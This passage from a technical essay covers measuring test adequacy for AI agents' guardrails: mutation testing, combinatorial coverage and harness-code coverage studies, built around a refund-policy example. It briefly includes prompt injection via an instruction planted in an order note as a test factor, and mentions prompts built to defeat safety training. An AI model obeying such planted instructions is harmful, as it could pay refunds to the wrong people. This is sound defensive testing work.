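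Suppose the engineer proves only that the refund guardrail always returns "allow" or "deny". That proof would succeed for almost any code in the function body, so the comparison with $200 and the identity lookup would both be uncovered. Proving the full truth table would cover them.

### Planting faults in a policy

Most teams have tests rather than proofs, and mutation testing applies the same idea to a test suite. A tool makes copies of the program or policy, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A suite detects, or "kills", a mutant if at least one test result changes. The method relies on the assumption that tests that detect many small faults will usually detect larger ones.

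Martin and Xie, in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, designed mutants for the XACML policies described earlier. Their fault model has two groups of faults. Syntactic faults imitate typing mistakes, such as "demo:6" for "demo:5", which an automatic format check can't detect if both are real resources. Semantic faults misuse the logic of the policy language, for instance by choosing the wrong way to settle conflicts between rules. In one sample policy, changing "first applicable" to "permit overrides" would permit every request, because the last rule permits everything.

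They implemented the model as 11 mutation operators, which are recipes for making one kind of change:

- Eight make the target of a policy set, a policy or a rule, or the condition of a rule, always true or always false.
- Two change how the engine combines conflicting policies or conflicting rules.
- One reverses a rule's effect, from "permit" to "deny" or from "deny" to "permit".

None of these operators changes a numerical limit or adds a rule, though a refund guardrail could plausibly contain either mistake. The next table lists four mutants of deny = (A and not M) or not V. In each, any denial still overrides a permission unless noted otherwise. The tests are the four that gave full MC/DC. Three are for a verified customer: $350 without approval, $50 without approval and $350 with approval. The fourth is $50 for an unverified customer.

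| Mutant | The fault | Where the decision changes | Do the four tests detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The approval rule ignores the manager and denies every refund over $200 | a large approved refund to a verified customer | yes |
| Reversed effect | The approval rule permits what it should deny | a large unapproved refund to a verified customer | yes |
| Shifted threshold | "At least $200" replaces "over $200" | an unapproved refund of exactly $200 to a verified customer | no |
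| Added permission | The guardrail allows any refund to a customer tagged "VIP" | any refund to a VIP that the policy denies | no |

The suite detects two of the four mutants, so its mutation score is 50%. Adding a test with a refund of exactly $200 raises the score to 75%. The VIP mutant is harder to detect because it gives the same result as the original in all eight rows of the truth table unless a test customer has the tag, and nothing in the written policy would prompt a tester to include a customer who has it.

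### Mutants that no test can detect

Some changes have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a tool adds "and the customer is verified" to the approval rule. R2 already denies every refund to an unverified customer, so all eight decisions stay the same. This is an equivalent mutant, and no test can detect it. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

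If the equivalent mutant stayed in the denominator, the original four tests would score two out of five, or 40%, instead of 50%. Martin and Xie's "mutant-killing ratio" divides by all mutants, so it is not directly comparable to a mutation score.

Whether a mutant is equivalent can depend on facts outside the rule. Replacing "over $200" with "at least $200.01" makes no difference if the shop pays only in whole cents, but it would matter if the harness converted currencies and passed on an amount of $200.004.

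For eight rows, a script can compare every decision. For larger policies, Martin and Xie used Margrave, a tool that compares two policies and produces requests on which they disagree. Margrave couldn't handle changes to rule conditions or some ways of combining rules, and they found that running the requests took less computing than comparing the policies.

An equivalent mutant can point to a problem in the policy. Reversing a rule's effect should always change some decision. If it doesn't, the rule must be unreachable, which Martin and Xie call a strong sign of an error. Duplicated rules can also produce equivalent mutants. In one policy set from Fedora, open-source software for managing digital content, two of the 13 policies were identical. Removing one of them changed no decision, so Martin and Xie's tool generated no test for the rule inside it.

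### Permissions that no sentence mentions

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an added permission can go undetected by an entire class of tests. The system uses several language models to turn written access policies into a graph in the format of NGAC, an access-control standard from the US standards institute NIST. Some connections in the graph permit a group of users to perform an operation on a group of resources, and others forbid it. A verifier then checks the graph against the original sentences, using tests that a language model wrote from them.

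The researchers tested the verifier by planting faults in graphs for four sets of policies, from a hospital-records system (two versions), a conference-management system and a university's course registration. They used eight mutation operators, such as deleting a permission, reversing its direction, turning it into a prohibition, or adding a permission between a group of users and an unrelated group of resources.

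On the first two graphs, the verifier detected none of the 60 added permissions. Each of its tests checked whether the graph agreed with some sentence, and no sentence mentioned the added permissions. Habib and colleagues then required every permission and prohibition to carry the identifier of a sentence it came from. On identical graphs, turning this requirement on raised detection from 0% to 100%. Across all eight operators, the revised verifier detected 915 of 918 mutants. The three it missed were all on a connection that already contained an error, which hid the new fault.

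That result makes the verifier look better than it is, because the planted permissions had no sentence identifier and the new check looks for missing identifiers. A language model that misreads a sentence would still attach the identifier. The researchers recognised this and designed four more operators that keep the identifiers in place, based on mistakes their system had made. The verifier detected at least 96% of the faults of three kinds, but only 11 of 120 of the fourth kind, in which a permission for one item becomes a permission for the larger category that contains it. For example, permission to edit a patient's ID number might become permission to edit the whole patient record. Every test about the ID number still passes, since access to the record includes access to the number.

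This mistake is easy to make with an agent's tools. A policy might let the shop's agent tell unverified callers whether an order has shipped, but a careless translation might give the agent access to the entire order, including the delivery address. Habib and colleagues tried another check, which flags a permission for a person to review if its source sentence names something more specific than the permission covers. It caught 114 of the 120 faults and flagged between 2.3% and 5.3% of the correct permissions.

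The shop can borrow both checks, which a test suite built only from the policy will not perform. Someone should trace every rule in the engine to a policy sentence, which would expose the VIP exception if nobody had authorised it. A reviewer should then compare how much each rule permits with what its sentence grants.

### Detecting a mutant when behaviour is random

A rule-based guardrail gives the same answer to the same call, so one changed result is enough to detect a mutant. An agent's behaviour varies between runs even when nothing has changed, so under the usual definition every mutant of an agent, and even an exact copy of the original, would appear to be detected after a few runs.

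Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report on regression testing for agents, proposes a statistical definition. It comes with 12 mutation operators in four classes:

| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| Prompt | replace a word with a synonym; reorder instructions; add irrelevant text; delete an instruction |
| Tools | remove a tool; reorder the list; put misleading information in a description |
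| Model | swap in a comparable model; swap in an older or weaker one |
| Context | cut the input short; add irrelevant documents; reorder its parts |

The tester runs the original agent and the mutant repeatedly on the same scenarios. The suite detects the mutant if at least one of three differences appears on some scenario. The first is a change in the overall verdict between "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive". The second is a difference in pass rates of at least a chosen minimum, with a p-value below a chosen threshold. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two agents behaved alike. The third is a significant difference in the distribution of outputs, or of features such as the number of steps.

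Suppose the shop deletes the instruction to verify customers from the agent's prompt, and requires a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a p-value below 0.05 to count a change. If the original agent asks for identification in 95 of 100 runs and the mutant in 80 of 100, the difference is 15 points and the p-value is well below 0.01, so the suite detects the mutant. If each agent is run only 20 times and the counts are 19 and 16, the difference is still 15 points but the p-value is above 0.1, so the mutant survives unless the verdict or some other feature changes.

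The definition is a reasonable start, but a team could misuse it in several ways. One is to ignore the number of comparisons. If a team tests 20 independent scenarios at a 5% threshold, an agent compared with an exact copy of itself has a 64% chance of showing at least one "significant" difference. The definition includes no correction for this, so the team should use a stricter threshold or confirm each detection with fresh runs.

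Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent to the original if a set number of trials reveals no significant difference, and leaves it out of the score. Too few trials can therefore raise the score. Suppose a suite detects six of 12 mutants and the team presumes that four of the others are equivalent. The score is six out of eight, or 75%. If longer runs later show that those four do behave differently and the suite still misses them, the score falls to six out of 12, or 50%. Reporting the number of excluded mutants would help readers judge the score.

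A significant difference also isn't necessarily a fault. A mutant that asks for identification more often than the original would count as detected, as would a better model that finishes the task in fewer steps. For a safety rule, the team should count a detection only if results on that rule get worse.

None of the 12 operators changes a guardrail's rules or the harness code that calls them. A high score would show that the suite detects changes to the agent's prompt, tools, model and context. The shop would still need mutants of the refund rule, which it can test with constructed calls and no statistics.

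### Expected answers that move with the fault

Even a test that reaches the right situation needs an independent source for the correct answer. Suppose the guardrail reads its $200 limit from a settings file, and the tests use the same file to work out the expected decisions. If someone changes the limit to $2,000 by mistake, the guardrail will allow an unapproved refund of $1,500, and the tests will still pass because their expected decisions are based on the same wrong limit.

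The same thing can happen with a generated checklist. If the guardrail and the test judge both used the airline checklist with the wrong baggage allowance, they would agree, and no number of tests would reveal the mistake. Habib and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their verifier. A language model writes the verifier's tests from the policy sentences, so a pass means that the graph is consistent with those tests, which may be wrong.

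Mutation testing doesn't automatically solve this. Martin and Xie decide whether a request detects a mutant by comparing the mutant's response with the original policy's response, which treats the original as correct. If a programmer wrote "at least $200" by mistake, one possible mutant changes it to "over $200", which is the intended rule. A request for exactly $200 would detect this mutant and raise the score, even though the mutant is correct. Their method shows that a set of requests can tell two policies apart, but a person still has to check that the original's responses are correct.

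The simplest remedy is to write each expected result as a fixed value taken from the policy, such as "deny" for $350, a verified customer and no approval. The team can then plant a fault in the guardrail, or in any file it shares with the tests, and run the whole test process, including the step that produces the expected answers. If every test still passes, either no test reached the fault or the expected answers changed with it.

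Other tests have a correct expected answer but compare it with the wrong thing. For example, a test might check only that the agent's reply contains "I can't issue that refund", but the reply could contain those words even after the refund has gone through.

Schuler and Zeller proposed a measure for this problem in 2011, called checked coverage. It counts a program statement only if the statement ran and its result influenced something that a test checked. A tool finds these statements by tracing backwards from each check:

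checked coverage = statements that influence a checked result ÷ all statements

Suppose seven of the guardrail's ten lines of code work out the decision and the other three write an audit record. A test that runs all ten lines but checks only the decision gives 100% line coverage and 70% checked coverage. The difference comes from the audit record, which the test doesn't check. In experiments on seven open-source projects, Schuler and Zeller found that checked coverage was even more sensitive to missing checks than mutation testing.

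The idea also applies to obligations. If a suite exercises all eight rows of the refund rule, but the tests for two of them check only that the agent was polite, the shop should report 75% coverage instead of 100%.

Checked coverage still doesn't measure how strict a check is. A test that accepts either "allow" or "deny" depends on every line that produced the decision, so all seven lines count as checked, but the test would pass on all four of the refund mutants.

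## How much of the space of input combinations has been tried?

The tests of the refund rule all missed the VIP exception because no test customer had the tag, and the written policy gave testers no reason to create one. In combinatorial testing, the tester lists everything about a situation that might affect the result, then counts how many combinations of these factors the tests have tried.

Each thing that can vary is a factor, and the options listed for it are its values. The refund rule has three factors with two values each: A (the amount is over $200), M (a manager has approved the refund) and V (the customer is verified). A t-way combination fixes the values of t factors. "Over $200 and not verified" is a 2-way combination, or value pair. Adding "not approved" makes it a 3-way combination.

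### Every pair of values in the refund rule

Three factors form three pairs of factors, and each of those has four value pairs, so there are 12 to cover:

| Factors | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and M | small, not approved | small, approved | large, not approved | large, approved |
| A and V | small, not verified | small, verified | large, not verified | large, verified |
| M and V | not approved, not verified | not approved, verified | approved, not verified | approved, verified |

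One test contains three of these pairs, one from each row. Four tests can therefore cover all 12 if no pair appears twice, and only two sets of four tests manage it. Written as the values of A, M and V, they are:

- 000, 011, 101 and 110
- 001, 010, 100 and 111

A covering array is a set of tests that contains every valid t-way combination at least once. Both of these sets are pairwise (2-way) covering arrays, but each misses a serious fault. The second set omits 101, a large unapproved refund to a verified customer, which is the only case that the approval rule alone denies. All four tests would therefore still pass if someone deleted that rule. The first set includes 101 but omits 111, so a guardrail that refuses every refund over $200, even with approval, would pass all four of its tests. Each fault changes the decision for only one of the eight 3-way combinations, and four tests can cover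 only four of them.

Pairwise testing does better with the VIP exception if the tester thinks to make "VIP" a factor. Every pairwise array for the four factors includes a test with an unverified VIP. The policy denies that customer's refund but the faulty guardrail allows it, so the test catches the fault.

### Ten factors with three values each

The reduction is much larger with more factors. Ten factors with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full combinations. The 45 pairs of factors have nine value pairs each, for a total of 405, and the 120 groups of three factors have 27 value triples each, for a total of 3,240.

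Covering the 405 pairs takes at least nine tests, because any two factors have nine value pairs and each test contains only one of them. Nine tests are not enough, though, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 14 as the size of the smallest array for this case.

Two simpler strategies make a useful comparison. A tester can try every value at least once, or start from a typical "base" case and change one factor at a time. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, derive how many combinations each is sure to cover. For ten three-valued factors, their formulas give:

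| Strategy | Tests | Value pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Every value at least once | 3 | 135 of 405 (33%) |
| One change at a time from a base case | 21 | 225 of 405 (56%) |
| Smallest pairwise array | 14 | 405 of 405 (100%) |
| Every full combination | 59,049 | 405 of 405 (100%) |

The pairwise array covers more pairs than the one-change strategy with fewer tests because every test changes many factors at once. This also makes a failing test harder to explain. Covering more pairs doesn't always reveal more faults. In one study that Kuhn and colleagues cite, with 128 faults planted in five programs, changing one factor at a time found as many faults as the pairwise tests.

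The number of tests needed to cover every pair grows slowly as the tester adds factors. For yes-or-no factors, n tests can cover every pair among at most C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Four tests are enough for three factors, five for four factors, and ten for 126.

Covering every triple takes more tests than covering every pair. Each test contains 120 triples of the ten factors, so the 14 pairwise tests can cover at most 1,680 of the 3,240 possible triples, or 52%.

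### Measuring a suite that already exists

Few teams build their tests as covering arrays, but any suite covers some combinations, and a tool can count them without running the system:

total t-way coverage = valid t-way combinations that appear in at least one test ÷ all valid t-way combinations

Kuhn and colleagues define several related measures, which the eighty tests from the opening example can illustrate. Each test involves a small refund without approval, half for verified customers and half for unverified ones.

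| Factors | Value pairs covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A and M | 00 | 25% |
| A and V | 00, 01 | 50% |
| M and V | 00, 01 | 50% |

Total 2-way coverage is five of 12 value pairs, or 42%. Simple 2-way coverage is the share of factor pairs whose value pairs all appear. None of the three factor pairs meets this condition, so it is 0%. Minimum coverage is the lowest figure in the last column, 25%. (p, t)-completeness is the share of groups of t factors with coverage of at least p. Two of the three factor pairs reach 50%, so (0.5, 2)-completeness is 67%.

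The minimum is especially useful because an average can hide one badly tested pair of factors. Here the minimum comes from the amount and the approval, neither of which any test has varied. Adding tests 011, 101 and 110 to the existing suite would cover the seven missing pairs of values.

Even careful test suites have gaps of this kind. Engineers wrote more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with 82 input variables, and Kuhn and colleagues found that the tests fully covered 82% of the pairs of variables. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) reports that manually written tests at Bombardier Transportation, a train manufacturer, covered an average of 78.6% of 2-way combinations, 57% of 3-way combinations and 13% of 6-way combinations.

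### How many factors does a failure involve?

Covering pairs or triples of factors is worthwhile only if few failures depend on more than three factors. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* collects studies of medical devices, a browser, a server, a NASA database, network security software and TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers planted the errors in the TCAS study, while the other failures occurred naturally. The largest number of factors that interacted to cause a failure ranged from four to six, depending on the study.

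*Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) reports that testing every pair of input values would detect about 70% of faults, every triple about 90%, and every 6-way combination all the faults in the systems examined. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reports a range of 70% to 95% for two variables. R&D World gives the example of a medical device that resets at the wrong moment because of a particular combination of temperature and pressure.

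NIST calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". One reason for caution is that much of it comes from failures that people noticed and recorded. For example, one NIST report analysed 342 software failures that had led manufacturers to recall medical devices. A fault that needs six unusual conditions will rarely cause a failure in use, so records like these may include too few such faults.

All of these studies also concern conventional software. They are relevant to the code of a rule-based guardrail, though the two faults in the refund rule needed three factors each. They provide little evidence about language models, and no comparable count seems to exist for the failures of AI agents. *STELLAR* (2026), a tool that searches for inputs on which language-model applications fail, is compared with tests built from 4-way combinations of features. The comparison measures how many failures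 each method finds, so it doesn't establish how many features a failure needs.

The closest test is on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) took 1,500 questions and damaged the image, the text or both. It used five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text damage, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Each question therefore had 20 damaged images, 20 damaged texts and 400 combinations of the two.

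Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, the two strongest of the four models, correctly answered 540 and 658 questions, respectively, both undamaged and with each kind of damage alone. But they got 29% and 26% of those questions wrong under at least one combination of damage. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" with a blurred image and with misread letters in the question, but answered "brown" when both were present.

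Wan and Wang then asked how many of these vulnerable questions a pairwise array would find. They used four factors: the kind and strength of damage to the image, and the same two for the text. A 25-test array covers every pair of values from any two factors. The next table shows the share of vulnerable questions for which 25 tests found a failure.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
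|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that other models failed most often | 80% | 80% |

If a single pair of values had been enough to make a question fail, every array would have found that question. So for more than two-fifths of the vulnerable questions, no pair was enough. The arrays worked better than random choice, but starting with the strongest damage worked better still.

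Random variation does not explain these results. When Wan and Wang repeated the tests, about 90% of the failed ones failed again, while fewer than 1% of the matching successful ones changed result. However, the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and none was acting as an agent. Each combination also used one fixed set of typing errors, so some failures may depend on which letters changed rather than on the kind and strength of damage.

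### A factor model for the refund agent

For a whole agent, the tester needs more factors than the rule itself mentions. The shop might start with these:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Tool | order lookup; refund |
| Amount | none; under $200; exactly $200; over $200 |
| Manager's approval | none; for this refund; for another order |
| Identity check | not attempted; failed; succeeded |
| Source of the instruction | the customer; text inside an order note |
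| Language | English; Spanish |
| Session length | short; long enough for the harness to delete early messages |

The first four factors come from the policy, and the last three come from ways an agent might go wrong. For example, the agent might look up an order and read a note in which someone has planted an instruction to pay a refund. The last three factors should not affect the guardrail's decision, and including them tests whether they do.

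The values chosen for each factor matter as much as the factors. The list includes "exactly $200" because a wrong threshold shows up only at that value. The identity check may also need finer values. *AdaT²* (2026) describes a simulated bank whose agent may change an account only after the customer correctly gives two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address. Six pairs are possible. A team that always tests with the date of birth and email would miss a guardrail that rejects the phone number and address. Making each detail a separate yes-or-no factor would show that the other five pairs had not been tested.

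A language model can suggest values missing from the policy. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses one to list sequences of tool calls that a user might trigger and styles of delegating a task. The styles range from urgent requests to cases where the user has given up the right to confirm a choice. The shop could add "how the customer asks" as an eighth factor, with such styles as its values.

### Combinations that cannot occur

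The seven factors have 576 full combinations and 137 value pairs, but some of these make no sense. For example, an order lookup has no amount, a refund always has one, and a lookup can't have an approval "for this refund". Testers record these facts as input restrictions, and a tool removes the excluded combinations from the denominator.

Here, the restrictions exclude six pairs. Four combine a tool with the wrong kind of amount, and one combines a lookup with an approval for this refund. The sixth, no amount with an approval for this refund, follows from the others because without an amount there is no refund to approve. That leaves 131 valid pairs and 264 full combinations.

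Without the restrictions, 100% coverage would be impossible, and the coverage figure would overstate how much had been tested. Each test contains 21 value pairs. If the harness rejects a lookup because it has an amount, the other 20 pairs never reach the guardrail, but a coverage tool that reads only the list of tests would still count them.

The same problem arises with sequences of tools. *AgentRaft* (2026), a method for finding agents that pass on more data than a task requires, does not try every order of tools because there are too many and a large number are meaningless. It builds a graph of which functions can use one another's results and tests paths through it. If the graph were missing a link, every path that uses that link would go untested.

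A wrong restriction can hide a fault. Suppose the agent is prompted to end the conversation after a failed identity check. The tester concludes that a refund can't follow a failed check and excludes the combination, which removes five pairs and leaves 126. But the guardrail has a bug that marks the customer as verified once any check has run, even if the customer failed it. Coverage can reach 100% of the 126 pairs without the suite testing a refund after a failed check, where the shop could pay the wrong person.

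The tester mistakenly excluded something the agent should not do, which is the kind of case the guardrail exists for. A restriction is safe if the harness or the data format makes the combination impossible. Even "a refund always has an amount" holds only if the harness rejects calls without one, so a separate test should send a call with no amount. The team should publish its restrictions with the coverage figure.

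### How many tests the model needs

The amount and the identity check have 12 value pairs between them, so a pairwise array needs at least 12 tests, and 12 are enough. In an array of 12, each of those pairs appears exactly once, so only one test has a verified customer asking for more than $200. That refund either has a valid approval or doesn't, so no array of 12 tests can include both the blocked and the allowed case for the approval rule.

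The shop can solve this by covering every valid 3-way combination of amount, approval and identity check, and everything else in pairs, which takes 33 tests. For most guardrails, it is sensible to choose a higher t for factors that appear together in a rule, because the rule shows which factors interact.

A script that sends constructed calls straight to the guardrail can run all 33 valid combinations of the first four factors in very little time. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) takes this approach for 32 tools that share 16 security policies, and evaluates all 120 pairs and all 560 triples of the policies. Like MC/DC, covering arrays are more useful when each test is a full conversation with the agent. Only full conversations can properly test the language and the source of the instruction, since a constructed call has neither.

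### Comparing the tests with live sessions

A team that already has an agent in use can compare its tests with what customers actually do. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define a measure for comparing any two sets of data. Applied to live sessions and tests, it is

coverage difference = t-way combinations in live sessions but not in the tests ÷ all t-way combinations in live sessions

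Suppose last month's sessions included four kinds of refund request: small ones from verified and unverified customers, and large ones from verified customers with and without approval. These contain nine of the 12 value pairs for A, M and V. The eighty tests cover five of those nine and miss the other four, so the coverage difference is four ninths, or 44%. The result depends on the order of comparison, and in the other direction the difference is 0% because every pair in the tests also occurred in a live session.

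With this measure, the tester doesn't have to decide which combinations are possible, because the logs contain only combinations that happened. For the same reason, it can't reveal an attack nobody has tried yet, so a guardrail team also needs total coverage.

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker use the same kind of comparison to find the cause of a failure, looking for combinations that appear in failing tests but not in passing ones. Suppose the guardrail skips the identity check whenever a manager has approved the refund, and the shop runs the array 000, 011, 101 and 110. Only 110 fails. Its three value pairs appear in no other test, so any of them could be the cause: large and approved, large and unverified, or approved and unverified. The tester then runs 111 and 100. Both pass, which rules out the first two pairs and leaves approved and unverified as the cause. This elimination works because the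 guardrail is deterministic. For systems that behave randomly, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker suggest looking for combinations that are much more common in failing tests.

### Who chooses the factors?

The main objection to these measures is that customers write free text. Two messages can have the same language, length and purpose, yet a single phrase can make an agent respond to them differently. No short list of factors captures such differences, and the coverage score depends on which factors the tester chooses to list.

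The 25 tests in Wan and Wang's experiment cover 100% of value pairs when the kind and strength of damage are separate factors. The tester could equally treat the image version and the text version as two factors with 20 values each, and the same tests would then cover 25 of 400 pairs, or 6%. A team can also raise its score without adding a test by dropping a factor or merging several values into one.

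In a short 2025 workshop paper, *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman accept part of this objection. They use combinatorial coverage to estimate a model's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it can be expected to work. For models that learn directly from raw data such as images, they use each item's metadata, like the time of day or type of landscape, as factors. They warn that leaving out an important factor or including irrelevant ones can make the coverage figure misleading.

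To find out which factors matter, an experimenter can train a model on data that leaves out one combination of values, then compare its accuracy on test items with and without that combination. The experimenter repeats this for each combination. For a system that recognises aircraft in satellite images, the image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were right and the share of aircraft it found. The season affected only the share of aircraft found, and the maximum camera angle affected neither.

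A company that rents a language model can't retrain it this way, but it can run otherwise identical conversations in English and Spanish and compare the outcomes. If they differ, language belongs in the factor model; otherwise, the company has some grounds for leaving it out, at least until it changes language models.

Some evidence also suggests that coverage of well-chosen factors predicts how a learned model will perform. Cody and colleagues trained a network to recognise upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position on a map that a second network had learned from the images. With digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of images whose pairs of factor values had all appeared in training, but only 18% of images with at least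 one new pair.

Another of their results is less convincing. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell and the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 0% to 28%. But a more natural measure would be the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training, and this stayed between 5% and 10% with no steady trend. The relationship also disappeared when the researchers left out the fourth factor, the only one that depends much on rotation. They had chosen it for that reason, and a tester who didn't know in advance that rotation would reduce accuracy might not have included it.

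Cody and colleagues present these results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who had found no relationship between coverage and errors. But Li and colleagues were writing about coverage of the units inside a network, while the digit experiment measured coverage of the input data. The experiment supports choosing factors that describe the inputs, but it doesn't answer Li and colleagues' criticism of measures based on a network's units.

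Factors can also be taken from the model itself, which avoids a hand-written list of values. *RACC* measures which safety-related concepts a set of prompts activates inside a language model, and some of its metrics count combinations of concepts. In its experiments, adding redundant or irrelevant prompts barely raised the scores, while adding prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training raised them more. This approach requires access to the model's internal activity, which a team using a commercial model usually doesn't have.

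For the shop, it makes sense to use factors for facts that the tester can set exactly, such as the amount, the approval record and the result of the identity check. To vary the wording, the tester can write several messages for each row of the array, with different phrasing and degrees of pressure, and report how many there were. The extra messages don't change t-way coverage, but each one gives the agent another chance to misread the customer.

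## What coverage has been measured on real agents?

Most of the coverage figures so far come from aviation, hardware design and access control. A few research groups have also measured coverage on working agents and language models. They counted program code, the tools and paths an agent uses, the behaviour of cooperating agents, and concepts inside a model, but not policy rules.

### The code that handles the model's output

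The most detailed measurements come from Xiong and colleagues, who examined ten open-source agents. They focused on harness code that depends on the model's output. A statement depends on the output if it uses a value from the model or if such a value determines whether the statement runs. In the shop's harness, the line that reads the amount from a proposed refund uses a value from the model. The line that logs a denial also depends on the model's output, because it runs only after the guardrail has rejected a proposed call. The line that opens the database connection at startup does not depend on the model's output.

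The dependence can pass through any number of steps. A refund rule written in the harness's programming language belongs to this code because it compares an amount from the proposed call with $200.

To find model-dependent code automatically, the researchers wrote a program that marks every place where a model's reply enters the harness. It then follows those values through assignments, data structures and function calls until it finds no further statements that depend on them. The researchers chose agents with a recent release, a test suite they could run, and at least 10,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. On average, model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, probably because harnesses often use a model's reply to decide what to do next.

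The developers' existing tests ran an average of 44.27% of the model-dependent lines and 41.18% of its branches. The average mutation score was 33.60%, so about two-thirds of the deliberate faults went unnoticed. The agents differed enormously:

| Agent | Main use | Lines | Branches | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | coding | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | coding | 68% | 62% | 61% |
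| OpenClaw | general purpose | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | fixing software issues | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | coding | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | fixing software issues | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | operating a web browser | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | code review | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | research reports | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | data-driven research | 5% | 7% | 4% |

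The mutation scores are calculated over all mutants, including any that no test could detect, so they are probably a little lower than they would be under the definition used earlier. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that tests ran, but these mutants caused no test to fail.

Writing more tests doesn't guarantee higher coverage. OpenHands has 2,646 tests and Kimi Code has 595, although the two programs are similar in size. Xiong and colleagues found that Kimi Code's tests include reusable tools for imitating the rest of the system: functions that build realistic model replies, scripted models that replay a whole exchange, and local stand-ins for outside services. Developers can use these to put the harness in almost any situation. OpenClaw's tests also contain many imitations, but its developers mostly assembled them case by case, so each new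 situation takes more work to set up.

### Why policy guards did better

Xiong and colleagues also randomly sampled 700 branch conditions from the model-dependent code. Two people independently classified what each one checks, with almost perfect agreement (kappa 0.96). A branch condition counted as fully covered if tests had produced all its outcomes.

| What the branch condition checks | Number in sample | Fully covered |
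|---|---|---|
| whether a value is present and has the right structure | 330 | 22% |
| whether a value matches a particular value or pattern | 233 | 30% |
| whether a size or number passes a threshold | 107 | 19% |
| whether a policy permits something | 30 | 50% |

Policy guards had the highest share fully covered, at 15 of 30. With only 30 guards, the true share could plausibly be between a third and two-thirds.

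The explanation the researchers suggest also makes the result less reassuring. Developers often put a policy behind a single function that returns a decision, so a test can replace that function with a stub. Suppose the shop's harness contains this line:

`if refund_policy(call) == "deny": reject(call)`

One test makes the stub return "deny" and another makes it return "allow". Together they fully cover the branch and confirm that the harness obeys the policy's decision. The refund rule never runs, so they don't test the decision itself. Both tests would still pass if someone deleted the identity check from `refund_policy`.

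The rule's comparison with $200 would probably count as a threshold check, the category with the lowest share covered. Coverage was also low for error-recovery code, where nine of 51 branch conditions were fully covered. A guardrail may depend on that code when an identity lookup fails.

### Generating tests for the harness

The same study introduces HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write the missing tests. It looks for model-dependent code that the existing tests don't reach, prompts the model for a test that reaches it, and repeats. General-purpose test generators work in much the same way, but HarnessTester adds information about what the researchers call contracts, the conditions that parts of a harness rely on when they exchange data. For example, a tool's result may have to carry the identifier of the call that requested it.

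HarnessTester gives the model this information in two ways. Its prompt instructs the model to respect the expected data formats, the required earlier steps and the way components call one another. The model can also request the definition of any class or function it needs to imitate. For example, if a test needs a refund call, the model can look up the call's required fields.

With GPT-5-mini and two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25. On GPT Researcher, line coverage rose by 69 points. Removing the information about contracts roughly halved the average gains. On OpenClaw, the mutation score barely changed, as the new tests detected only 185 more of its 46,967 mutants.

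The researchers then collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed but no test available at the time could expose. They gave HarnessTester the location of each bug but no description or fix. Its tests exposed 43 of the bugs (17%), compared with 15 when it had no contract information and two for the general-purpose generators. It missed the other 207 despite having their locations, and it raised seven false alarms. In one of these, the test omitted a required field from a tool call and could pass only if the harness handled the omission.

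In the latest versions of the agents, HarnessTester found 122 genuine bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the researchers submitted the paper, and one received an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

One of these bugs was in Browser Use, which saves a history of its actions and should replace passwords and similar values in that history with placeholders. Its code did this for plain text and simple lists but ignored nested lists. HarnessTester's test put a fake credential in a table row, and the credential appeared unchanged in the saved file. A test with the credential in a simple list would have run the same function and passed, so line coverage would not have revealed the fault.

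### Tools, paths, states, boundaries and models

AgentAssay, the regression-testing framework whose mutation operators appeared earlier, measures what the agent does instead of which code runs. Bhardwaj defines five kinds of coverage, each between 0 and 1:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tool coverage | tools used in at least one test ÷ tools available |
| Decision-path coverage | distinct paths seen ÷ estimated number of possible paths |
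| State coverage | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct states seen and λ is a chosen constant |
| Boundary coverage | parameter boundaries tested ÷ all parameter boundaries |
| Model coverage | language models tested ÷ language models the agent should support |

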